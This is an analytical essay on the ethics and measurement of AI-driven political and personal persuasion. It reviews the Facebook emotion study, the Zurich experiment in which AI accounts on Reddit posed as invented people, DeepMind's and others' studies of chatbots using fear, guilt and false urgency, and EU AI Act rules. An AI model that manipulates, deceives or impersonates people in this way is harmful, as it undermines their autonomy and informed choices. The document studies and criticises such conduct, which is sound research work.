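Another version of the defence is that every wording pushes voters one way or another, so the campaign might as well choose the direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car. A passenger can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

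Even if the advertisement is manipulative, it may still be justified. Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator could save a city by playing on a terrorist's emotions, most people would want the interrogator to do it. A common view is that manipulation counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, a sender who could achieve nearly the same result openly and calmly should do so. The campaign can easily check this with a response predictor, which can estimate how much less persuasive a calmer script would be. If the difference is a tenth of a point, the campaign has little basis for claiming that it needed to frighten people.

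Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong when it is. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons. The first is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, meaning their ability to run their own lives. The second is that it replaces the choices of people who know their own circumstances with the choices of outsiders who don't. The second reason fits political steering well. A model may correctly predict that closed hospitals will frighten a voter in rural Ohio but have no information about whether she has more pressing reasons to vote for the other candidate.

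Manipulation may not always reduce autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, and that researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming it does.

Consent can fully remove the objection to steering people. People who buy a ticket for a horror film have agreed to let the director frighten them. But nobody can consent to an influence they don't know about, and many ethicists think that consent obtained by manipulation isn't valid. A platform that uses a response predictor to word its consent requests could end up manipulating people into consenting, because the wording that gets the most people to click "agree" may work by discouraging them from thinking about what they are agreeing to.

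### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In the best-known case of steering emotion without meaningful consent, which Sunstein recounts in *Manipulation*, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012 to see whether this would change the emotions people expressed. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University.

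Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time users opened the feed, Facebook left out some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. Each post of the chosen kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

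People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, too small to notice in a single person. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that even tiny effects add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across a network of Facebook's size. The study measured only words, so it gives only indirect evidence that anyone's mood changed. It also reports averages, which can't show whether the change mattered to someone who was already depressed.

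Facebook didn't ask these users for permission or tell them afterwards. According to the article, they had given informed consent by accepting the company's data use policy when they opened their accounts. *Forbes* later reported that the policy didn't list research as a use of their data until four months after the experiment. Even if it had, users wouldn't have learned from it that Facebook would try to alter their emotions, and they could have declined only by leaving Facebook.

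Cornell had decided that its ethics review didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern, a formal warning that stops short of a retraction. The journal said that Facebook might have collected the data in ways that were not fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and of letting participants opt out. It also acknowledged that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects.

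Some bioethicists defended the study by arguing that Facebook was already altering feeds every day without asking users, and that an experiment at least shows what the alterations do. They were right that the experiment was not much different from ordinary ranking, but that similarity is as much a reason to worry about consent to ordinary ranking as to excuse the experiment.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

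Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Over about four months, ending in early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary members. The forum's volunteer moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it.

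Some comments responded only to the post. Others came from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. For a third set, a language model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their past posts, and the reply used these guesses. The instructions for this step falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In some comments, the AI also posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

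In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by people. The human comments were whatever other members wrote, so the comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers have not published a full version that would let others check the result.

The moderators complained that the researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content, never asked permission, and used members' personal histories to influence them. They asked the university to apologise and to block publication. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they had read every comment before posting it.

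A university ethics committee had warned beforehand that the project was exceptionally challenging, and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal. As criticism grew, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

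The forum's members had asked strangers to change their minds, which few voters ever do. But they had agreed to hear arguments from people speaking for themselves, not from a model that had a profile of them and a made-up life story. When people consent to persuasion, they consent to a particular persuader and method, so a voter who signs up for a party's text messages hasn't agreed to every method the party might use to choose those messages.

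### Whose consent matters

Both experiments raised the question of consent from the people who received the content. The people whose data trained a response predictor also have a stake in it, as does the wider public, whose debates and elections it may change.

Developers can ask each person for consent to train a predictor if they collect the data for that purpose. CVS Health's suppliers appear to have done something like this for the company's digital twins. Getting consent is much harder with old data. The people whose responses make up the SocSci210 dataset agreed to answer researchers' questions, but not to help build a tool for persuading others. Notifying people is useful only before training, while they can still refuse. Opting out later removes a person's record from the dataset, but a model already trained on it stays the same until the developer retrains it, and nobody can recall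 copies that others have downloaded. A panel that represents the contributors and approves each new use would suit them better, because nobody can foresee every use when they hand over their data.

Individual consent is practical in a laboratory or at the start of a chatbot conversation, but a campaign can't get it from everyone who might see a television advertisement. It could instead include a line saying that it chose this version for its predicted effect on viewers. Such a line would be easy to add, but people may overlook it or not understand why it matters. In a 2026 survey, about four in ten American voters said they had got election information from an AI-generated search summary, and only 53% of them had known that AI wrote it. Even someone who fully understands an influence can still be affected by it, as Klenk's example of the marketing expert shows.

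Recipients can opt out of text messages and personalised feeds, but not easily out of billboards. Opting out may not undo the effects of earlier exposure. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found there. After a study involving deception, researchers normally debrief participants by explaining the experiment to them. If a campaign debriefed voters after election day, they could no longer change their votes. Ethics committees can represent recipients when researchers run the test, but Facebook's users had no committee and the Zurich committee could only advise.

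Individual consent makes no sense for a whole public. If everyone had to agree, one person could stop a campaign from running any advertisement, and if agreement from some were enough, the rest would not have consented. Nobody can opt out of an electorate either. Notice is more useful to the public than to individual recipients, because a few attentive people can act on it for everyone else. If the Ohio campaign had to publish its twelve scripts and their fear scores, an opponent or a journalist could tell voters about them before the election. A report published after the election could not affect that race, but the public could still use it to demand different rules for the next one.

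That leaves approval by representatives, the only one of these forms of consent that can bind everybody. The hard part is choosing the representatives. Elected politicians have a conflict of interest because they use these tools to win elections, and the winners have the least reason to restrict them. A panel of randomly chosen citizens or a body with members from rival parties would have less of a conflict. The moderators of r/changemyview came close to filling this role. Nobody had elected them, but they knew the members and enforced a published rule, and the researchers could have asked them before posting anything.

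### Why refusing isn't enough

Refusing to take part does very little to stop a response predictor from working on other people, or even on the person who refuses.

Suppose a company has shown a message to 100,000 users, half of whom clicked on it, and uses the result to predict how other people will respond. The standard error, or typical random error, of this estimate is about 0.16 percentage points. If half of the users withdraw their data at random, it rises to about 0.22 points, which the company would hardly notice. The company can still predict how those who withdrew would react by looking at similar people who stayed. If the people who withdraw have unusual views, the predictions about them will get worse. But a campaign can still send messages based on bad predictions, as the stereotyped simulations of minority groups show.

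Refusing to receive messages does little more. In a hypothetical election, 49.8% of voters support a candidate, and an advertisement raises support by 0.5 points among those who see it. If a fifth of voters block the advertisement, and they are otherwise similar to the rest, overall support still rises by 0.4 points and the candidate wins with 50.2%. The winner then governs everyone, including the people who blocked the advertisement. At least 60% of voters would have to block it to prevent the victory, and each voter has little reason to do so because one refusal would not change the result.

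People who refuse still listen to people who didn't. In the simplified model of AI-edited posts, opinions shift as much among people who never use the tool as among those who do, because both groups read the same posts.

Letting people opt out can leave the remaining audience easier to steer, because the people most likely to opt out are probably those most wary of persuasion. If the sender retrains the predictor on those who stayed, it will learn what works on a more trusting group, with fewer recorded objections. The right to opt out is still worth having because it protects people from unwanted calls and intimate profiling. But protecting an election or a public debate requires limits on the sender that apply no matter how many people have agreed, such as a ban on ranking political messages by the fear they cause.

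### What voters accept

Survey results are no substitute for consent, but they show what people would likely refuse. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,568 likely American voters conducted for the foundation of the political consultants' trade association.

| Campaign use of AI | Unacceptable if undisclosed | Unacceptable if disclosed |
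|---|---|---|
| A video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
| A synthetic voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Writing fundraising emails and text messages | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure won over only 2% to 5% of voters, so most people who dislike one of these uses don't think a label makes it acceptable. This suggests that policies relying on notice alone may not work well. The consultants' association told Greenwood that voters are more comfortable with behind-the-scenes work such as analysing data and brainstorming, and grow more concerned as the potential for deception rises.

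Choosing the most frightening of twelve true scripts falls between these categories. The scripts contain no deception and the choice is made behind the scenes, but its only purpose is to affect the public. None of the results Greenwood reports covers this case. Most voters have probably never considered that using AI for data analysis could lead to using it to optimise fear, so a campaign shouldn't take their tolerance of the first as permission for the second.

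In three studies in 2024 with more than 7,600 Americans, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 2025) divided campaigns' uses of AI into running the campaign, reaching voters and deceiving them. Reaching voters included testing and optimising messages and personalising appeals. People generally disliked AI in campaigns and were especially critical of deception, which they saw as breaking the rules of fair politics. Because the category of reaching voters is broad, a person's opinion of it might be quite different from their opinion of a response-predicting model set to maximise fear.

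One of the three studies was an experiment with 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some read that one of the parties had used AI deceptively, while a control group read nothing about it. The party's favourability didn't fall significantly among either its supporters or its opponents. Learning about deceptive uses did increase support for stricter regulation, including a ban on all AI development. If a party doesn't lose voters' support by deceiving them, a campaign that frightens them with true information is unlikely to lose much support either.

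## Testing a response predictor and the influence it gives

If a campaign loses so little support by frightening or deceiving voters, the public can't rely on elections to discourage these tactics. Someone has to test how using a response predictor affects the audience. A test can measure the tactics in the messages, such as lies or appeals to guilt, or the change in what people think, feel and do.

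Researchers need to measure both how much a chatbot changes people's opinions or behavior and what tactics it uses. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to rush people into signing a petition, and nobody signs. Researchers who measured only change would miss the attempt to trick people. If a second chatbot moved opinion by 10 points with accurate and relevant facts, they would record a large effect but couldn't tell from the number that people had good reasons to change their minds. Researchers who measured only tactics would catch the first chatbot, but they wouldn't know whether it had any influence.

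### Google DeepMind's study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictional. About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent information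 in the other half.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming an out-group, sowing doubt about people's surroundings, and sowing doubt about their own perceptions. Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate. It also did so in 8.8% of replies when it was given only a goal, so a sender can get some manipulation without asking for it.

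Afterwards, participants gave their opinions again and could use part of their bonus payment to support their choice, by donating to a campaign group, investing it or buying a trial of the supplement. The first three rows of the table cover only people who began on the opposite side.

| | Cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot with orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
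| Changed sides on investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Bought a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy, chatbots ordered to manipulate people used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as those without such orders, but the orders made no statistically significant difference to how many people changed sides. The chatbots also raised the share of people willing to sign a petition from 34% to about 40%. The only statistically significant effect on money was on investing.

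People changed their beliefs and behaviour less after conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and changed their beliefs more after ones in which it blamed an out-group or sowed doubt about their surroundings. This doesn't show that fear fails to persuade, because Gemini may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers also counted an appeal to fear only if it exaggerated or invented a danger, so the Ohio campaign's true advertisement about closed hospitals wouldn't have counted.

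Figures like 30.3% make the measure of tactics look more reliable than it is. The model that counted them was right on about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones, where experts and ordinary raters also disagreed with each other.

How safe or dangerous a topic looks can also depend on what researchers compare the chatbot with. Here they compared it with cards, and the health cards looked like reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the chatbot seemed weakest on health. When Hölbling and colleagues compared language models with human persuaders instead, the models did better on health than on politics.

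Results from India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests only in its home market could miss problems elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues tested only chatbots that do the persuading themselves, not campaigns that use a model to write or choose their messages.

### Advice with a hidden incentive

People who ask a chatbot for advice may not expect persuasion. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and the UK each choose an everyday question, such as whether they could trust companies with their data, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as making the person more dependent on the chatbot, or beneficial, such as supporting their wellbeing. Sometimes the model also had a profile of the person.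 Before and after the conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests".

The researchers then scored every conversation with existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine measures had correlations between -0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14. GPT-4o did all the scoring, and a stronger model might do better. But the results fit the DeepMind finding that more manipulative tactics do not necessarily produce more influence.

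Shen and colleagues also used their collection of conversations, PUPPET, to test four language models as response predictors. Each model read a conversation and the person's starting rating, then predicted the final rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Most of the models also tended to predict too high or too low. GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average, and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 were 2.8 points too high. Adding people's profiles made little difference, except that one model's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42.

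Despite these correlations, even the best of the four models, GPT-4o, predicted individual changes only slightly better than guessing the average change for everybody. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so that guess would typically be off by 22 points, while GPT-4o was typically off by 20. The models could also read the person's side of the conversation, which may have contained clues such as "I hadn't thought of that", but a campaign scoring a message before sending it would not have those clues.

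A company that wants to monitor its own chatbot has the whole conversation, so this kind of prediction suits it better. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot had both a harmful incentive and a personal profile. A company could use predicted changes in belief to choose conversations for a person to review, although it would miss many that need review.

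### Which models persuade best

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people in August and November 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. The chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour and about lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. The experiments measured how many more people ended up on the chatbot's side than in a placebo group. An effect of 20 points means 20 more people in every hundred, not that everyone moved 20 points along an opinion scale.

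In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for lower fees by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. On the minimum wage, their effect was 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for a video the researchers had tested in an earlier study. The typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, while the videos lasted a minute at most. A campaign would therefore need much more of each voter's attention to get the larger effect.

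The second experiment tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models. In some conversations the models were told only to persuade, and in others they were also told to rely on information. The table gives the effects in points.

| Model | Average | Instruction to persuade only | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
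| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect with one instruction and the smallest with the other. The estimates have standard errors of roughly 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but GPT-5's drop is large. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, but following that advice would have made GPT-5 much less persuasive. A response predictor's effect likewise depends on which model writes the messages and what instructions that model receives, so the whole system needs testing under several instructions, and again whenever its owner replaces a part.

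Chen, Kalla and Le also looked for tactics without a preset list. They had one language model compare conversations and propose ten strategies, and another rate how much each conversation used them. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, for example by calling their representative. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and a chatbot may suggest a phone call only after someone already agrees. But calls to action are not among DeepMind's eight tactics, so a test limited to known forms of manipulation could miss other tactics that change opinions.

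### Why simulated people can't replace real ones

Testing on people is slow and expensive, so some developers test on language models instead. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models try to persuade another model. The ten models changed its opinion in 82% to 99% of attempts, counting any movement in the intended direction as a success. In a separate voting task, they succeeded 65% to 94% of the time. People are much harder to persuade, and in the PUPPET conversations their median change in belief was close to zero.

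Tests on simulated people can also be misleading about which model is most dangerous. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the lowest success rate of the ten at changing opinions but the highest at changing votes. GPT-5.2 moved the simulated person's opinion the least, whereas the closely related GPT-5 ranked second of four in tests on real people. The comparison between the two GPT models is loose because the topics and instructions differed.

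Liu and colleagues also trained two small models to resist persuasion. Against the same persuaders, the average change in the models' opinions fell by 62% and 49%. Since retraining the target can more than halve a persuader's score, the score is weak evidence of how much that persuader could influence the public.

Moore and colleagues give an even clearer warning against trusting tests on simulated people. They compared five leading models with a program that only repeated that the statement under discussion was true, or that it was false. Against an ordinary simulated person, the program beat four of the five models. When the researchers gave the simulated person a description of how its beliefs fitted together, the program beat all five. A campaign that trusted this test would stop making arguments and just repeat its claims.

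Simulated people also respond to different features of a message than real people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on 3,016 pairs of replies from r/changemyview. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. The models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A safety test that relied on these models could therefore approve a message that persuades people by frightening them.

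*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, which matched 391 British participants with simulated versions of themselves. Both read the same three Reddit comments on each of three topics. The simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. Five of the six models avoided a consistent bias in one direction when given each person's real starting opinion, but failed to do so without it. Details such as age and personality did not consistently help.

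GPT-4's success at forecasting survey experiments doesn't contradict these results. It predicted average effects across large groups, often for very different treatments, while these studies examined how particular people respond to particular arguments. But even a good simulation would be a poor test of a response predictor, because a simulated audience is itself a response predictor. If both make the same mistakes, their predictions will agree and the test will look like a success. Chen, Chen and Li found that the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

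Simulated conversations can give an early warning of the tactics a chatbot might use, but they can't measure its influence. Akbulut and colleagues ran some alongside their main studies, partly because they could test the model more aggressively without exposing anyone to its replies. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Both rates were more than twice those in conversations with people.

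### What a full test would measure

None of these studies tests a response predictor the way a campaign would use it. The table draws on their methods and the problems described in earlier sections to suggest what such a test would need. Nobody has yet proposed or run the complete test.

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Gain from selection | Randomly show people the predictor's choice, a random script from the same set, or a placebo |
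| Differences between groups | Compare predicted and real effects for each group |
| Truthfulness | Check the facts in the winning and rejected scripts, and ask viewers what they now believe |
| Emotional harm | Ask viewers how they feel immediately and some days later |
| Persistence | Measure the gain again after a month |
| Competition | Repeat the test with an opponent's advertisement |

The comparison with a random script is the most important part. If the Ohio campaign compared its winning advertisement only with a placebo, it would learn the advertisement's effect but not how much the predictor contributed to it. The scripts should have the same length and format, so that they differ only in how they were chosen. Adding a group that sees the staff's favourite script would show whether the predictor is better than the method it replaces.

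An advertisement can mislead without containing a false statement, so researchers could also test what viewers believe after watching it. After the advertisement about rural hospitals, they could ask how many hospitals closed and who voted for the cuts. If people who saw the script the predictor chose answered less accurately than people who saw a random script, the predictor would be favouring misleading scripts, even if every script passed a fact-check.

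An average can hide serious harm to a small group of viewers. If an advertisement raises anxiety by 30 points in 5% of viewers and has no effect on the rest, the average rises by only 1.5 points. The test results should therefore also include how many people reacted strongly, and whether the script chosen by the predictor caused more strong reactions than a randomly chosen one.

Competition could reduce a predictor's political effect while increasing its harm. Suppose the Ohio campaign and its opponent each gain 1 point by using a predictor to choose more frightening advertisements. The gains cancel out, so the election result stays the same, but voters see two frightening advertisements instead of two ordinary ones. A test of one campaign alone would overstate its advantage and miss the fear caused by its opponent's advertisement. To measure the combined effect, researchers could show each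 person one advertisement from each side and choose at random whether each side's advertisement was selected by its predictor.

### How many people a test needs

Small gains are difficult to detect because people's opinions vary for many other reasons. For a test that compares two equal groups, the standard formula is

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gain)².

A test needs about 7,600 people in each group, or 15,200 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 1-point gain at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. This assumes a standard deviation of 22 points, as in the PUPPET study.

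| What the researchers want to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A gain of 2 points | 1,900 |
| A gain of 1 point | 7,600 |
| A gain of 0.4 points, if that is all that remains of 1 point after a month | 47,500 |
| A gain of 1 point among an eighth of the population | 61,000 |

Short advertisements may change opinions more evenly than long conversations do. If the standard deviation were 11 points, each of these numbers would fall by three quarters. But even large existing studies are not precise enough to reliably detect a gain of 1 point. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, with 12,988 people, the estimated effect of a single chatbot on a single issue had a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so the experiment could reliably detect effects of about 3 or 4 points.

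The test also needs many sets of scripts, because showing the predictor's choice to 7,600 people and another script to 7,600 others compares only two advertisements, not two ways of choosing them. With the correlation of 0.4 used earlier, about one in four of the predictor's choices is worse than the average script, so a single comparison could easily make a useful predictor look useless. Even if researchers could measure every effect perfectly, they would need about 15 separate sets of twelve scripts to detect the gain reliably. A vendor's success with one campaign is therefore almost no evidence that its predictor works.

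### Testing harmful influence on people

Researchers have to show a message to people to find out how well it frightens or misleads them. Akbulut and colleagues limited the harm by inventing the products and charities, and no money was at risk in a real market. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deception and took a quiz to check that they had understood it. A DeepMind review committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work. Shen and colleagues also had ethics board approval. They avoided topics such as self-harm and illegal activity, and told participants afterwards what the chatbot's hidden incentive had been.

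These precautions make the results less informative about serious harm. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated manipulation when more is at stake. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of its study, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind has released its materials so that others can repeat the work, but is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when it involves deeply held personal beliefs.

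Explaining a deception afterwards works well when it was about an invented supplement, which people can then forget, but less well for real political opinions. The chatbots in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le changed people's views on current political issues, and Yale University's human subjects committee judged the research exempt. In the second experiment, the chatbots argued against each person's existing views, so the effects on the public partly cancelled out, but a participant could still have come away with a worse-founded opinion.

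Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a different test. They could show the Ohio advertisements to people in other states, who can't vote in the race but would know less about the candidates and might be easier to influence. They could measure how well a predictor picks the most reassuring health leaflet, since a predictor that does this well may also be good at picking the most frightening one. Or they could remove harmful messages instead of adding them, as Piccardi and colleagues did with hostile posts for some of their participants. For example, volunteers could let researchers block advertisements that campaigns had chosen to frighten people, while a comparison group saw only what it would have seen anyway.

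Researchers can also study influence that has already happened. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics that AI agents used in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Such work exposes nobody to new manipulation, but the people in the Reddit conversations never agreed to take part. If covert experiments still lead to useful publications, researchers also have less reason to ask permission first.

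Even a large and careful test can miss rare harm. If none of the 7,600 people who saw an advertisement had a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,500. In an audience of 5 million, that would be 2,000 people. The advertisement therefore has to be monitored after release, with a way for viewers to report harm and someone outside the campaign who can take it off the air.

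## Laws, company rules and outside oversight

Someone outside a campaign can take its advertisement off the air only if a law, a contract or a company's rules give them that power. The advertisement about closed rural hospitals is a useful test of whether anyone has that power. It is true, and the staff chose it because a response predictor rated it the most frightening of twelve. The European Union has the most rules that might apply, so the first case to consider is a party in an EU country running the advertisement instead of a campaign in Ohio.

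### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Offenders risk a fine of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
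2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by substantially weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The party clearly uses an AI system. It is less clear that the system uses a manipulative technique, because the predictor only scores scripts and the advertisement is what frightens voters. However, the guidelines give the example of a system that plays sounds or shows images to make people anxious, and they also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even if nobody meant to manipulate, so the party couldn't defend itself by showing that its staff never intended to frighten voters.

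Distortion would be harder to prove. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission says can appeal to emotion as long as it is open and accurate and leaves people free to judge for themselves. Under a principle the guidelines take from consumer law, accurate information can still mislead if the way it is presented distorts people's decisions. But authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the audience. An advertisement that changes the minds of 2% of viewers could decide an election, but it will rarely seem to have impaired the average viewer's judgement.

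The party's best defence is probably that the harm condition isn't met. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which wider harm to society can compound. Voting for a different candidate isn't on the list, and a week of poor sleep is probably too brief to count. Severe reactions in 2,000 of 5 million viewers might count, since the Commission considers how serious the harm is and how many people it affects. It also considers whether the sender could reasonably have foreseen the harm, so a party has a reason not to test for severe reactions, because testing would create the best evidence against it.

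A companion ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but not proof that those people were less able to make an informed decision. Secretly sending the hospital advertisement to anxious parents would probably not break this ban, because ordinary anxiety is not a disability. The Commission also excludes loneliness, because anyone may experience it, although exploiting it could still break the main ban. A chatbot that pressed a voter with dementia to donate their savings would be a much clearer violation.

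The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text adds bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but no new ban on persuasion. The amendment didn't suspend the existing bans, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

### Is a simulated focus group high-risk?

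The AI Act also lists high-risk uses of AI, which are legal but come with duties such as managing risks, keeping technical records and arranging human oversight. One entry covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people don't directly see, such as tools for campaign administration or logistics.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this entry to several campaign tools. The classification depends on the purpose for which the vendor offers or advertises the system, not on whether the system achieves that purpose.

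| Tool | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises who receives political advertisements | Yes | Its purpose is to influence voters |
| Chatbot that argues for a candidate | Yes | It tries to persuade the voters it talks to |
| Drafts slogans that the party reviews and delivers | No | It only helps prepare material |
| Picks topics for the campaign to focus on | No | It helps organise the campaign |
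| Checks the tone of texts people have written | Can be exempt | It improves work that people have finished |

The draft doesn't mention simulated focus groups. A vendor could argue that the exception applies because only campaign staff see the simulated answers and scores. A critic could reply that choosing the most frightening advertisement is neither administration nor logistics. The Commission counts an advertising system that picks its audience as high-risk, even though voters there also see only the resulting advertisement and not the system's scores.

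But voters also see the slogans that a drafting tool produces, and the Commission leaves that tool out of the high-risk category, apparently because party staff review the slogans and send them out themselves. If so, a simulated focus group is probably outside the category when staff look at the scores and choose a script, and inside it when software automatically sends each voter the top-scoring version. This distinction is weak, because an employee who always approves the highest score provides no more protection than the software.

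A vendor that lost this argument could still claim the exemption for tone checkers by presenting its predictor as help with finished scripts. Under the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Digital twins of real voters would probably count as profiling, but invented voters who correspond to no real person would not. The profiling rule applies only to systems already in the high-risk category, so it can't make a predictor high-risk if the main exception excludes it.

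The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* asks the Commission to include voter analysis whenever the results are used directly in efforts to influence voters. That test would cover the hospital advertisement, no matter how many people approved the choice. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Even vendors of clearly high-risk systems don't have to meet these duties yet. The Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). France is due to elect a president before then, in spring 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so vendors have a reason to launch early.

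Once the duties apply, a high-risk vendor will have to register its system in an EU database, so outsiders would at least know that it exists, but it won't have to show voters the rejected scripts. The Commission regards political influence as legitimate, and the high-risk rules are meant to make the tools safer rather than restrict persuasion.

The Act's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, don't fill this gap. A party has to label an AI-made video that viewers could mistake for a recording of real people or events. It also has to disclose AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither rule requires the party to disclose that it chose a script because a model predicted the script would frighten people.

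### Political advertising and platforms in Europe

Under Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online must have collected the data from the people concerned and obtained their explicit consent. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions, and bans targeting people more than a year below voting age. Each advertisement must carry a label, the sponsor's name and an explanation of any targeting, including the use of AI.

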